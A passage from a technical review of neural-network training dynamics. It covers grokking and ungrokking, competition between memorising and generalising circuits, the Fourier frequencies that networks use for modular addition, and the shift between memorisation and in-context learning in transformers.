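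Varma and colleagues then predicted, before anyone had reported it, that a network that has already learned the rule should go back to memorising if it continues training on a dataset below the critical size, because memorisation is more efficient there. They trained networks on all the pairs until every answer was right, then continued on only a subset. Accuracy on the removed pairs dropped, to nearly zero when the subset was small, although the networks had seen no new data. They call this ungrokking. The subset size at which accuracy collapsed was the same for all the weight decay settings they tried, as expected if λ cancels out of the comparison. They repeated the experiment on nine other tasks, and accuracy fell in many of them, with a threshold that was mostly independent of weight decay.

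Ungrokking is the best evidence for the efficiency account. The network already fits every remaining pair, so the training loss does little to change it. A theory of why generalisation comes late does not obviously predict that it will reverse. The residual-error model also implies that ungrokking should get slower as λ falls and stop at λ = 0.

On this account, a network trained close to the critical dataset size could end up with either one circuit or a mixture of both, and a mixture would show as partial accuracy. Varma and colleagues call delayed generalisation to partial accuracy semi-grokking. To look for it, they trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended at partial accuracy, and one of them reached 83%. Many others stayed at partial accuracy for a long time but did not end there. One network trained on 1,532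 pairs got about 55% of unseen pairs right for ten million epochs (passes through the training data) before it reached 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect it had found a more efficient version of the rule.

In the residual-error model, only one circuit survives unless the efficiencies are exactly equal, so the model cannot easily explain mixtures. Varma and colleagues proved a more general result for circuits that give identical outputs on the training data. They assume that a circuit's norm grows as its strength to the power 1/κ, where κ is roughly the number of layers the circuit spans. The loss is lowest when only the most efficient circuit remains if κ is 2 or more, and when every circuit keeps some strength if κ is below 2. Their simulation used κ = 1.2, for which the formula gives an ideal mixture of eight parts generalising to one part memorising.

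A one-layer transformer multiplies more than two weight matrices between input and output, so the theorem seems to predict that only one circuit will survive. But when Varma and colleagues took networks that already generalised and continued training them on datasets of different sizes, the ratio of the two circuits' logits changed smoothly over six orders of magnitude. Perhaps real circuits don't give identical outputs, so each can correct some of the other's errors. Species in the Lotka–Volterra model can coexist for the same reason.

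The critical size also depends on the network's starting weights. A network that started from random weights reached about 70% accuracy with around 2,000 pairs, but networks that had first learned the rule kept 70% with 800 to 1,000. On small datasets, the networks that started with the rule also reached a lower training loss than the randomly initialised ones. The randomly initialised networks had therefore not found the best solution available, and a forecast based on efficiency alone would have been wrong about them.

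### What happens inside the networks

Nanda and colleagues could follow the two circuits separately because they knew which wave frequencies their finished network used for addition. At each stage of training, they measured the loss with only these frequencies left in the logits, which tests the generalising circuit by itself. They also measured the loss on the training pairs with only these frequencies removed, which tests how much the network still depends on memorisation.

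In their main run, the network memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 epochs. The ordinary loss then stayed flat on both training and unseen pairs until epoch 9,400, but the generalising circuit kept improving, and removing its frequencies increasingly hurt performance. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the weight norm fell sharply as the network lost its memorising components, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only in this phase. A smaller weight decay delayed the jump considerably, and without any regularisation these networks did not grok.

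This agrees well with the residual-error model, in which G grows steadily at a low level for most of the run. The model explains less well why, in a run that Varma and colleagues examined closely, the logits of both circuits rose between steps 200 and 1,500 while the total norm fell. Both circuits were probably becoming more efficient, perhaps by shedding useless weights, but the model treats efficiency as fixed.

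The two circuits are also hard to separate. Varma and colleagues attributed to memorisation whatever the trigonometric rule didn't explain, and they warn that this probably overstates the generalising circuit. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and only then apply them to earlier stages of training.

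The parity experiment of Merrill and colleagues is closer to the derivation's conditions, because they trained a network with a single hidden layer using stochastic gradient descent, not Adam. The few neurons that ended up computing the answer had about the same average norm as the others until shortly before accuracy jumped. After the jump, the rest of the network could no longer reproduce the full network's answers. A neuron's norm is not quite the same as a circuit's strength, because a neuron can have large weights that don't help compute parity.

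Merrill and colleagues also know of a network with only four neurons that solves the task, but none of their five training runs found it. Fewer neurons do not necessarily mean a smaller norm. Still, training selects among the circuits that have formed, and these may not include the most compact one.

### Smaller and larger networks

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, extended the account to networks of different sizes. They trained one-layer transformers on addition mod 113 and found that larger networks need less data to grok. A network of width 64 came close to perfect accuracy on unseen pairs with 3,000 training pairs, and one of width 32 needed 4,000. Larger networks could also memorise more. Huang and colleagues distinguish four outcomes, depending on how the number of training pairs compares with the memorisation capacity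 and the critical size:

- With more pairs than the network can memorise, it stores some of them and then learns the rule, at least partly, while training accuracy is still rising. They call this progression.
- With fewer pairs than both the capacity and the critical size, it memorises them and stays there.
- With a number of pairs near the critical size, it ends up with partial accuracy.
- With more pairs than the critical size but fewer than the capacity, it groks.

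Progression makes sense in terms of residual error. A network that can't store every answer can't make r small by memorising, so plenty of error remains to drive the growth of the generalising circuit, which doesn't depend on weight decay. Consistent with this, Huang and colleagues found that the norm rose when their smallest networks generalised and fell when larger ones grokked.

The scheme also accounts for a surprising effect of network size. With 2,600 training pairs, accuracy on unseen pairs rose with network width, dropped to zero for widths of about 24 to 40, then rose again. Networks in that range were large enough to memorise all the training pairs but too small for the rule to be the more efficient solution. With 4,000 pairs there was no dip. The scheme does not explain why the critical size falls as networks grow. Huang and colleagues measured this and built it in as an assumption.

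In another experiment, Huang and colleagues mixed 3,000 addition pairs with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction problems that had random answers. The network then had to be about 1,570 times larger before it generalised on addition. They suggest that memorising the random answers used up capacity that the rule needed, and giving the two tasks separate weights did reduce the size required. But the number of random answers made little difference, which is odd if capacity was the obstacle.

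*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* compares how quickly the two circuits form. Song and Ye trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on division and measured how long each took to generalise. They also measured how long networks of the same size took to memorise an equivalent amount of random data. Small networks generalised faster than they could memorise and showed no delay in generalisation, even when they had enough capacity to store the whole training set. As networks grew, memorisation sped up more than generalisation did, and grokking began near the predicted size, at which the two times were equal. Across ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, although grokking typically began at a size 32% below the prediction.

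They also extrapolated their fitted curves to predict that no network of any size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. They found five exceptions, at 173, 181 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199. This is a real but rough forecast from separate measurements. It concerns which of the two solutions appears first, not how long one takes to replace the other.

### How long the takeover takes

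In the residual-error model, the takeover time is proportional to 1/λ. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, found this relation in 293 training runs, where 1/λ explained 97% of the variation in the delay as they varied weight decay. They derive it differently, because in their theory weight decay shrinks the norm exponentially from its value after memorisation to the lower value that the rule needs. The delay is then the logarithm of the ratio of these norms divided by the rate of shrinkage. Both explanations predict the same scaling with λ, so it can't be used to distinguish them. Truong and colleagues could also use their formula to forecast the delay at the moment of memorisation, with an average error of about 35%.

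Other measurements disagree with the 1/λ law. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) finds a delay proportional to λ^(−0.64), so doubling the weight decay shortens it by about 36% rather than by half. It also finds that larger networks don't generalise faster, whereas Song and Ye found that they do. Different training conditions may explain why the two groups disagree, but so far there are no constants that transfer between experiments.

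Results on parity also conflict. Truong and colleagues saw no delay in any of their 15 runs on sparse parity, and the norm ended higher than it was at memorisation, a case in which their theory rules out a delay. Merrill and colleagues, however, saw grokking on a parity task.

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) described the causal link between norm and delayed generalisation as unclear. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) tested this link by holding the norm fixed throughout training. The networks grokked at every norm, but the delay grew exponentially with the norm. Setting the norm 10% above a reference value roughly doubled the delay. The norm affected the delay much more than the learning rate did.

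If a network still groks when its norm can't fall, then a falling norm doesn't cause grokking. Circuits can still compete under these conditions, because strength can move from one to the other while the total stays the same. With cross-entropy loss, the competition would also be slower at larger norms, roughly as observed. A larger norm lets the memorising circuit produce larger logits, which make the residual error exponentially smaller, and the difference in growth between the circuits is proportional to that error. This explanation is a guess from the model, and it doesn't show why the exponent was about twice as large in a network with attention.

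### From fixed features to changing features

The main rival explanation attributes grokking to a late change in a network's features (the internal quantities it computes from the input) rather than to efficiency. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, start from the kernel regime described above, in which a network fits its data while its weights hardly move. Such a network can only combine the features it started with. If these suit the task badly, it fits the training data but does poorly on other data. It generalises later, after it begins to change its features.

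They offer a counterexample to explanations based on weight decay. They trained a network with 100 hidden units on addition mod 23, using plain gradient descent, squared error and no weight decay. The network grokked, and its weight norm increased. Varma and colleagues admit that their efficiency account, as stated, does not cover this case. They reply that gradient descent may itself favour solutions with small weights, adding to the effect of weight decay, which would explain why grokking is slower without weight decay but still possible.

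Kumar and colleagues could also control the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant. Large constants lengthened the delay and small ones removed it, including in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had analysed. When the constant is large, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data, so the features stay as they were for longer, whereas a small constant means the features have to change from the beginning. *Position* (2025) accordingly treats grokking as a special case of a badly chosen starting point.

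Mathematical results support this picture in simplified settings. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) proves that grokking occurs in several setups with large starting weights and a small weight decay. Training first moves towards a solution that overfits, and a second tendency later corrects the overfitting. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes the later phase as a slow drift through solutions that fit the training data, towards those with a smaller norm. In both papers, weight decay mainly affects when the transition happens and how sharp it is.

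The two explanations are more compatible than they look. The replicator equation doesn't apply in the kernel regime but can apply once the features begin to change. Kumar and colleagues may therefore have explained why the generalising circuit starts late, which Varma and colleagues assume. But Kumar and colleagues explain little about which solution is stable once the features have changed, and so little about ungrokking.

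*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) adds a more mundane reason why competition between the circuits stops without weight decay. Once a network has memorised its data, the quickest way to lower the loss is to scale up all the logits. Eventually they are so large that the computer rounds the error to exactly zero, and learning ends. When Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential function in the loss with one that grows more slowly, networks grokked without weight decay. This is consistent with the residual-error model, in which the generalising circuit needs some remaining error to grow, since both weight decay and arithmetic that avoids this rounding can preserve that error.

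Standard weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, but the theorem of Varma and colleagues also covers other penalties. For a penalty on the q-th powers of the weights, a single circuit wins if κ is at least q. Penalising absolute values (q = 1) should therefore produce a single winner even in a one-layer network, where penalising squares would produce a mixture. The efficiency ranking of circuits can also change with the penalty, because a circuit with a few large weights may be more efficient than another under one penalty and less efficient under a different one.

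### Grokking in language models

Language models see most of their training text only once or a few times, so there is no fixed training set to memorise before generalising. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) instead separated seen from unseen examples using pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. They picked out the shortest phrase in each that contains the contrast, and counted the pair as seen if that phrase had appeared in the training text during a given period, and as unseen otherwise. For all five grammatical phenomena tested, the models improved on seen pairs before unseen ones. The relevant attention was concentrated in a few attention heads, the components that move information between words.

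This establishes a delay similar to grokking, but showing a takeover would require finding a memorising circuit for these phrases and watching it weaken as the grammatical circuit grew. Varma and colleagues also expect language models to behave less cleanly than modular addition, which has one cluster of fast, inefficient solutions and one of slow, efficient solutions, with nothing in between. A language model needs many kinds of circuits, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic. These vary widely in speed and efficiency, and few of them would produce a good training loss on their own.

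## Competing frequencies in networks that learn modular addition

Modular addition is one of the few tasks for which researchers can list the competing circuits before training starts. When p is odd, a network can add modulo p using waves at any of (p − 1)/2 frequencies, and each frequency gives a different circuit. All these circuits generalise, so the competition is between versions of the same rule rather than between the rule and a lookup table.

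When p is prime, no frequency is better than another, because multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant (mod p) preserves the addition table but turns one frequency into another. If some frequencies win and others lose, it must be because of the random starting weights or the choice of training pairs. This makes modular addition a clean test of whether starting values predict which frequencies win.

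### Numbers on circles

A circuit of frequency k places the number t at the angle 2πkt/p on a circle. For p = 59 and k = 1, consecutive numbers are neighbours. For k = 2, the next number along the circle is 30 higher (mod 59), because 2 × 30 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 59. Frequencies k and p − k give the same circle in opposite directions, so the 58 nonzero frequencies give 29 different circles.

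After adding the angles of a and b, the network gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. With one circle and p = 59, the cosine for the best wrong answer is 0.994. Different circles give high scores to different wrong answers, so combining circles widens the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one. With k = 1 and k = 8, the average cosine for the best wrong answer is 0.84.

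Ding and colleagues measured the circles in the embedding, the table of weights that assigns a vector of d numbers to each input symbol. If Eₙ is the vector for the number n, they compute

Fₖ = Σₙ e^(−2πikn/p) Eₙ

The squared length of Fₖ, called the signal, is large if the vectors trace out a big circle of frequency k. The signal is only a stand-in for a circuit's strength, because it measures the circle's size where the numbers enter the network, not how much the circle contributes to the output.

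### Which circles survive

Their standard network had a 128-dimensional embedding followed by two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. They trained it on 80% of the pairs mod 59, using Adam with weight decay. All 29 circles started with roughly similar signals. By the end of training, all but 3 to 5 had shrunk almost to zero.

To see what determines which circles survive, Ding and colleagues took 10 starting embeddings and trained each one 50 times, with different starting weights in the other layers and different training pairs. A circle's survival rate correlated with its initial signal at 0.85. They also changed the initial signal of a single circle, which survived in nearly every run when its signal was set far above the others and rarely when it was set far below. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because only the initial signal differed between the runs.

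The change in a circle's signal over the first four steps also helps predict survival. Nearly all signals fall at first because of weight decay, but those that fall least are more likely to survive. A linear classifier using the initial signal and this early change separated survivors from non-survivors with 83.8% accuracy. If 3 to 5 circles out of 29 survive, predicting that every circle dies is right 83–90% of the time, so the classifier is informative only if survivors made up a larger part of its data. Ding and colleagues don't report the proportions. The correlation of 0.85 describes averages over 50 runs, and in a single run a circle with a large initial signal can still die.

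More circles survived when the embedding had more dimensions, and Ding and colleagues compare dimensions to the resources of an ecosystem. However, each circle lies in a plane, so 29 circles need only 58 dimensions to avoid overlapping. An embedding with 128 dimensions has room for all of them, so a shortage of dimensions cannot explain why most circles disappear. Weight decay is a more likely cause. Without it, all the circles survived and the network failed to generalise, and the number of survivors fell gradually as weight decay increased from zero.

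The surviving circles also depend on one another. A trained network could no longer add when only one of its circles was kept. With two circles its loss was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero. Two circles can be enough, though. In another experiment, the starting embedding contained only the two circles that had ended up strongest in an earlier run. This network reached a loss of about 10⁻⁷ with just those two, sooner than the unmodified network. Two circles picked at random were not enough, and at least three survived in that case.

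When Ding and colleagues left only one circle in the starting embedding, some of the others grew back from a signal of zero, and the network ended up with four circles. Under the replicator equation, a circle that starts at zero stays there, but gradient descent can regrow it if later layers still have weights for it, as in the earlier example of an unbalanced circuit.

### Fitting an ecological model

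Ding and colleagues then looked for equations that describe how the signals change over time. They modelled these on the Lotka–Volterra equations, writing the growth rate of each signal xᵢ as a weighted sum of all the signals and all the products of two signals, and estimated the weights from a training run. The fit accounted for almost all the variation in the data (R² close to 1). But when they ran the equations forward from the initial signals, the errors accumulated and the solution quickly became unstable.

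They then dropped the products, which left a linear equation:

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ

When run forward in time, this equation tracked the real trajectories well, even when it was fitted with a method that sets most of the coefficients to zero. Some of the remaining coefficients were positive, meaning that a stronger signal in one circle went with faster growth in another, and some were negative.

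The quadratic model could fit so well and still fail at forecasting because forecasting is harder. The fit estimates the growth rate at each moment from the signals measured at that moment, so errors do not carry over. A forecast uses its own earlier output, and the model's product terms can amplify its errors. The quadratic model also had 464 coefficients for each circle, and the researchers fitted it to only the first 1,000 steps of training, so a high R² means little.

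The failure is weaker evidence against an ecological model than it first appears, because the equation was much more general than Lotka–Volterra. In a Lotka–Volterra system, every term in the equation for xᵢ contains xᵢ, which leaves 30 coefficients per circle. The equation Ding and colleagues wrote down also lets the product of circles 2 and 3 drive the growth of circle 1, which makes no sense for species. Their linear equation has 30 coefficients per circle too, so comparing it with a true Lotka–Volterra system would have been fair, but they don't report that comparison.

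The success of the linear equation is a more serious problem for the ecological picture. The equation has no factor of xᵢ multiplying the whole growth rate, and its constant bᵢ lets a circle grow from nothing. Ding and colleagues suggest that the network may be wide enough to approach the kernel regime, where growth is additive. Another possible explanation is weight decay, which at their settings removes 0.5% of every weight per step, and so about 1% of every signal. This decay follows a linear law, and most of the 29 circles do little except shrink.

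However, the linear equation can't explain which circles win. Except in borderline cases, a stable linear system reaches the same final state from every starting point, but the survivors in these experiments depend on the initial signals. The coefficients must therefore differ between runs, and we can learn them only from the run they describe. They would be predictive only if coefficients from one set of runs could forecast the survivors in another. The initial signal is a much cruder measure, but it passes a test of this kind.

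### Growth laws derived from the training equations

Several researchers have instead derived the growth of each frequency from gradient flow, mostly in networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs. Each neuron's contribution is a product of three weights, two from the squared input and one from the output, so it follows the faster-than-exponential growth law derived above for three layers.

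Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, gives the simplest version. Early in training, each hidden neuron changes independently of the others and climbs what Tian calls an energy function, which measures how well the neuron's activity matches the right answers. For modular addition with an odd p, every peak of this function is a single frequency, and all the peaks are equally high. In a simplified model of the climb, the amplitude α of each feature in a neuron grows as

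dα/dt = μα²

where μ measures how well the feature suits the task. The feature with the largest μ · α(0) takes over the neuron. If every μ is the same, as the symmetry between frequencies suggests, the largest starting amplitude wins.

The square has a large effect on the competition. Suppose two frequencies have the same μ, and one starts 10% smaller than the other. The table compares this law with ordinary exponential growth at the same rate for both.

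| Size of the leader | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up, exponential growth | 0.9 | 9 | 90 | 900 |
| Runner-up, growth as α² | 0.9 | 4.7 | 8.3 | 8.9 |

The runner-up stays at 90% of the leader under exponential growth, but falls below 1% when growth is proportional to α², even though it is just as good and the leader does not suppress it.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, derived a more detailed law from the cross-entropy loss. At each frequency, a neuron's input weights form a wave with amplitude α and phase φ (the angle at which the wave starts), and its output weights form a wave with amplitude β and phase ψ. Squaring the input doubles its phase, so the two waves fit together when ψ = 2φ. With D = 2φ − ψ as the misalignment, the equations are approximately

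dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt = pα² cos D

dD/dt = −p(4β − α²/β) sin D

A frequency grows quickly if its waves are aligned and shrinks if D is more than a quarter turn. Meanwhile, D moves towards zero, and moves faster as the amplitudes grow. The equations for each frequency do not contain the amplitude of any other frequency.

He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, after the idea that some parts of a network happen to start with weights that let them end up doing the computation. They prove that if all the frequencies in a neuron start with equal amplitudes, the one with the smallest initial misalignment comes to dominate, with a probability close to 1 for large p. This prediction holds for networks that start with small weights and train on the whole table, during the period before the outputs become large. In the paper's simulations with unequal starting amplitudes, a larger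 amplitude and a smaller misalignment both help a frequency to dominate.

Squaring neurons are convenient for the proof, but they make training unstable because a few neurons with well-aligned phases grow so much faster than the rest that they dominate the output. The main experiments therefore used ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Frequencies are not quite independent in ReLU neurons, because a neuron that starts with one frequency also picks up small amounts of the multiples of that frequency. The push towards the r-th multiple is weaker by a factor of about r².

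A follow-up, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), extends the analysis of squaring neurons to all finite groups (sets with an addition-like operation). Each neuron almost surely ends up with a single component, the counterpart of a frequency. For groups in which order doesn't matter, such as addition mod p, this is the component that dominated at the start.

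This result does not carry over fully to ReLU. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, proved that a single ReLU neuron can switch off permanently, with its weights spread equally over all frequencies. In an appendix drafted by the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, another neuron stays active but memorises one entry of the table. These outcomes have a positive probability, but it may be tiny. The main construction needs a neuron that initially responds to exactly one pair of numbers, which for p = 59 has a probability below one in ten trillion. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that He and colleagues split the weights into frequencies from the outset. Their analysis therefore assumes that frequencies are the right competitors and does not explain why training on the data should produce them.

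### When the data favour one frequency

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, studied a case in which the frequencies are not equally good. They divide the neurons of a network with small starting weights into dormant ones, which are too small to affect the output, and active ones. The overall size s of a dormant neuron's weights grows as

ds/dt = κs^(κ−1) U

where κ is the number of weights that multiply together, which is 3 for a squaring neuron. The utility U is the average match between the residual error and the output that the neuron would have at size 1. This plays the same role as the match to the residual error in the derivation of fitness above. Dormant neurons grow independently until one becomes active. The active neurons then reduce the error as far as they can, which changes U for the rest, and the process repeats.

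To apply this to modular addition, Kunin and colleagues represented each number by a shifted copy of one fixed pattern. A neuron's maximum utility at a given frequency is proportional to the cube of that frequency's amplitude in the pattern. Networks should therefore learn the frequencies from largest amplitude to smallest, and halving the amplitude should make the estimated wait eight times as long. In an experiment with p = 20 and amplitudes of 10, 5 and 2.5, the network learned the three frequencies in this order, and a simulation of the alternating process closely matched the training run.

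Here the data determine the winner, and the starting weights affect only the timing. With the usual input, a separate symbol for each number, all frequencies have the same amplitude, so the theory does not predict an order. The networks of Ding and colleagues fall between these two cases, because a random embedding gives the later layers a pattern in which some frequencies are larger by chance. If one treats that embedding as the input, the cubic rule implies that circles with large initial signals should grow first, which agrees with the correlation of 0.85. The comparison is loose, since those networks were deeper and also trained the embedding.

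### Why so few circles survive

None of these theories explains why only 3 to 5 of the 29 circles survive. Different frequencies can win in different neurons. When He and colleagues trained a network with 512 neurons on the whole addition table mod 23, nearly every neuron ended with a single frequency, but together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies.

The theories suggest that learned frequencies should not crowd out the others. Tian proves that once some frequencies have been learned, the energy function has peaks only at the missing ones. Kunin and colleagues find that neurons with different frequencies reduce the squared error independently, which means that the overlap Cᵢⱼ is zero in the Lotka–Volterra system derived earlier. The scores cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) of two different circles are uncorrelated across the answers c, so with squared error each circle corrects a separate part of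 the error.

He and colleagues built networks by hand with 128 neurons of fixed size and found that using more frequencies gave a lower loss. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.03 with four and less than 10⁻⁷ with eight, and it was lowest with all 11. A few frequencies are therefore no more efficient than many, and if efficiency decided the outcome, weight decay should favour many, at least in networks of this type. The learning rule also affects how many frequencies a network uses. On addition mod 31, which has 15 frequencies, *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports that a trained network needs an average of 6.7 frequencies for 95% of its accuracy after ordinary training with Adam, and 9.3 after training with an alternative rule called DFC.

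Cross-entropy loss and weight decay together could account for the small number of circles. Once a few circles give the right answer with high confidence, the gradient shrinks for every circle, including those that have barely grown. Weight decay keeps shrinking all the circles and, as shown earlier, eliminates the weakest first if the circuits have three or more layers. The same mechanism explains why a single circle isn't enough, because as long as the network confuses the right answer with its near misses, the gradient strengthens circles that separate them.

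None of the derivations above combines cross-entropy loss with weight decay, so this explanation is untested. If it is right, the networks of Ding and colleagues should keep many more of their 29 circles when trained with squared error and a small weight decay.

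## Memorisation against in-context learning in transformers

When a network learns modular addition, a memorising circuit usually forms first, and one that computes the rule later replaces it. Some transformers change in the opposite direction, first learning a solution that works on new tasks and later replacing it with one that works only on the tasks in their training data.

The solution that generalises here is in-context learning, in which the network works out a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. Suppose a prompt shows several labelled pictures, then an unlabelled one. The network can find the matching picture earlier in the prompt and copy its label, which also works for kinds of picture that never appeared in training. If each kind of picture had the same label throughout training, the network can instead recall the label from its weights. Both methods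 then give the right answer on the training prompts. Which one the network uses depends on how varied the training tasks are and how long training lasts, and the network can switch between them more than once in a single run.

### A race to remove the same error

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, studied a version simple enough to solve approximately by hand. Before training, they drew K random items, each a list of 63 numbers, and randomly gave each item one of two labels. A prompt contained N labelled items, usually 100, followed by a copy of one of them without its label. The network had one attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of ordinary neurons. It memorised the labels when K was well below 10,000 and learned to copy the label from the prompt when K was well above 10,000,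 with a sharp switch between the two.

One might expect this switch to happen when the network runs out of room to memorise. Nguyen and Reddy propose a race instead. They assume that the MLP memorises, that the attention layer copies, and that the final logit is the sum of what the two produce. Their simplified attention layer has only two adjustable numbers. β sets how strongly the layer concentrates on the matching item, and w sets how much the label it finds there adds to the logit. Early in training, these follow

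dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c₁/N) · w · e^β

Here c₁ is the average probability that the MLP gives to the wrong label. It starts at one half and falls as the MLP memorises, so the residual error is again a shared resource. The number c₂ lies between 0 and 1 and also depends only on the MLP. The in-context circuit has almost no effect on the MLP at this stage because it adds little to the logit.

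These are not replicator equations, because w can grow from zero. If we write a for e^β, the second equation becomes da/dt = (c₁/N) · w · a². Apart from the factor w, this is the faster-than-exponential growth found earlier for three-layer circuits. This growth explains why accuracy on new items stays at chance for a long time and then jumps.

Solving the equations approximately, for a network that starts with w = 0 and a small β₀, shows that the in-context circuit forms when

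2∫c₁ dt = N · √(2π) · e^(−β₀)

The left-hand side increases at the same rate as time while the MLP has memorised nothing, and more slowly as the MLP memorises. If the MLP memorises every item quickly enough, the left-hand side stops increasing before it reaches the value on the right, and the in-context circuit never forms.

To measure the clock's final reading, Nguyen and Reddy trained MLPs alone to memorise K items, with K between 500 and 50,000. The reading was finite in every case, so these MLPs had enough capacity, and it grew as K^0.7. Setting it equal to the right-hand side predicts that the threshold value of K grows as N^(1/0.7), or N^1.43, where N is the prompt length. Doubling the prompt length should therefore raise the threshold by a factor of about 2.7. The exponent measured in the full transformer was 1.41. The prediction was not fitted to this result, because the 0.7 came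 from networks with no attention layer. The theory doesn't predict the constant of proportionality, so locating the threshold still takes some training runs.

Nguyen and Reddy tested five other predictions on the transformer, and all of them held:

- With an unlimited supply of items, the median time to acquire in-context learning was proportional to N.
- Some runs took far longer than the median. The time depends exponentially on β₀, which varies by chance between runs.
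- With K = 9,666, close to the threshold, about 250 runs split into those that acquired in-context learning fairly early and those that never did, with few in between.
- After in-context learning appeared, the loss on prompts without a matching item was about −½ log of the loss on new items. The in-context circuit has a loss of about e^(−w) when there is a match. Without a match it copies a random label, which is wrong half the time and then costs about w.
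- In-context learning often failed to appear when every prompt had equal numbers of the two labels.

In ordinary prompts, the more common label is slightly more likely to be right, so raising w reduces the loss even before the network can find the matching item. Balanced prompts remove this early benefit. Near the starting point, w then grows at a rate proportional to β, and β at a rate proportional to w, as in the two-weight circuit that led to the replicator equation. If the starting values have the wrong signs, the network can end up in a worse solution.

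In the same model, in-context learning can also disappear after it has formed. The in-context circuit, whose strength is w, removes most of the error, so memorisation slows by a factor of about e^w but doesn't stop. With weight decay λ on w, the circuit's strength settles where w · e^w = c₃/λ. Here c₃ measures how much the MLP has left to memorise, so in-context learning fades as memorisation nears completion. For λ = 0.001, w is 5.2 when c₃ is 1, 1.7 when c₃ is 0.01, and 0.6 when c₃ is 0.001.

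This explanation depends on an unusual training setup, in which Nguyen and Reddy had to apply much stronger weight decay to the attention layer than to the MLP. In the two-circuit model of grokking, uneven weight decay would raise the residual error that one circuit needs to survive without raising it for the other. The in-context circuit can then lose even if it is more efficient.

### Four strategies for one task

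Other tasks have more than two strategies. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on random sequences generated by Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Each network was trained on fresh sequences from a fixed set of 4 to 2,048 chains, usually with ten symbols.

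A network can predict the next symbol by retrieval, working out which of the training chains probably produced the sequence, or by inference, estimating the probabilities from the sequence alone. Either method can use the frequencies of single symbols or of pairs of neighbouring symbols, which makes four strategies. Retrieval with pairs predicts the training chains best, while inference with pairs does best on new chains.

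Park and colleagues wrote down the exact predictions of each of the four strategies. At many points in training, they then found the weighted average of the four that came closest to the network's predictions. The match was almost perfect throughout. With 64 training chains, the network first used inference with single symbols and then inference with pairs. After about 1,000 steps, retrieval with pairs slowly took over, and performance on new chains got worse. With 128 chains and a different way of encoding position, retrieval with single symbols came first and lasted much longer. These changes were not visible in the training loss, which fell smoothly.

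The weights are shares in the sense of the replicator equation, measured at the output. Four weights chosen separately at each point can fit many things, so it is better to test them on data not used in the fit. Park and colleagues fitted the weights on sequences from the training chains, and the resulting mixtures correctly predicted how performance on new chains would rise and fall. They could also reconstruct the training chains from the network's neurons when retrieval dominated, but not when inference with pairs did. This suggests that the weights reflect something inside the network. Park and colleagues give no equation for how the weights change, so they can describe a takeover but not forecast it.

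Which strategy dominated depended on the network's width and the number of symbols. In the standard network, inference with pairs appeared with 64 or more chains, but a network four times as wide needed at least 1,024. Park and colleagues think retrieval forms relatively faster in wider networks, much as Song and Ye found for memorisation in grokking. With two symbols instead of ten, the chains were so easy to store that inference with pairs almost never dominated, even with 2,048 chains.

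### Rivals that share parts

Nguyen and Reddy assume that the two circuits have separate weights, which is plausible when an MLP can memorise while an attention layer copies. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer networks with attention layers but no MLPs, and found circuits that shared weights. The training data were pictures of handwritten characters from 12,800 classes. Each prompt had two labelled pictures and a third to label, which always belonged to the same class as one of the first two.

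Singh and colleagues' networks learned to copy the label of the matching picture, but later switched to choosing, from the labels in the prompt, the one they had stored for that class. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning, or constrained recall for short. When the right label was in the prompt, even next to the wrong picture, the network chose it over the other label 98.7% of the time. When the right label was missing, the network was right only 0.08% of the time, so it was not relying on recall alone.

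To see which strategy dominated, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the prompt, so that in-context learning and constrained recall gave opposite answers. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to about 20 million training sequences, while the balance shifted from in-context learning to constrained recall. Almost all of the change was in the first layer. At first, its heads passed information from each picture to the label after it, so the second layer could find the label next to the matching picture. Later, they attended to the label itself. The second layer picked out a label and copied it to the output throughout. Replacing the second layer of networks from earlier in training with the one from the end of the run hardly changed their behaviour, except at the very beginning of training.

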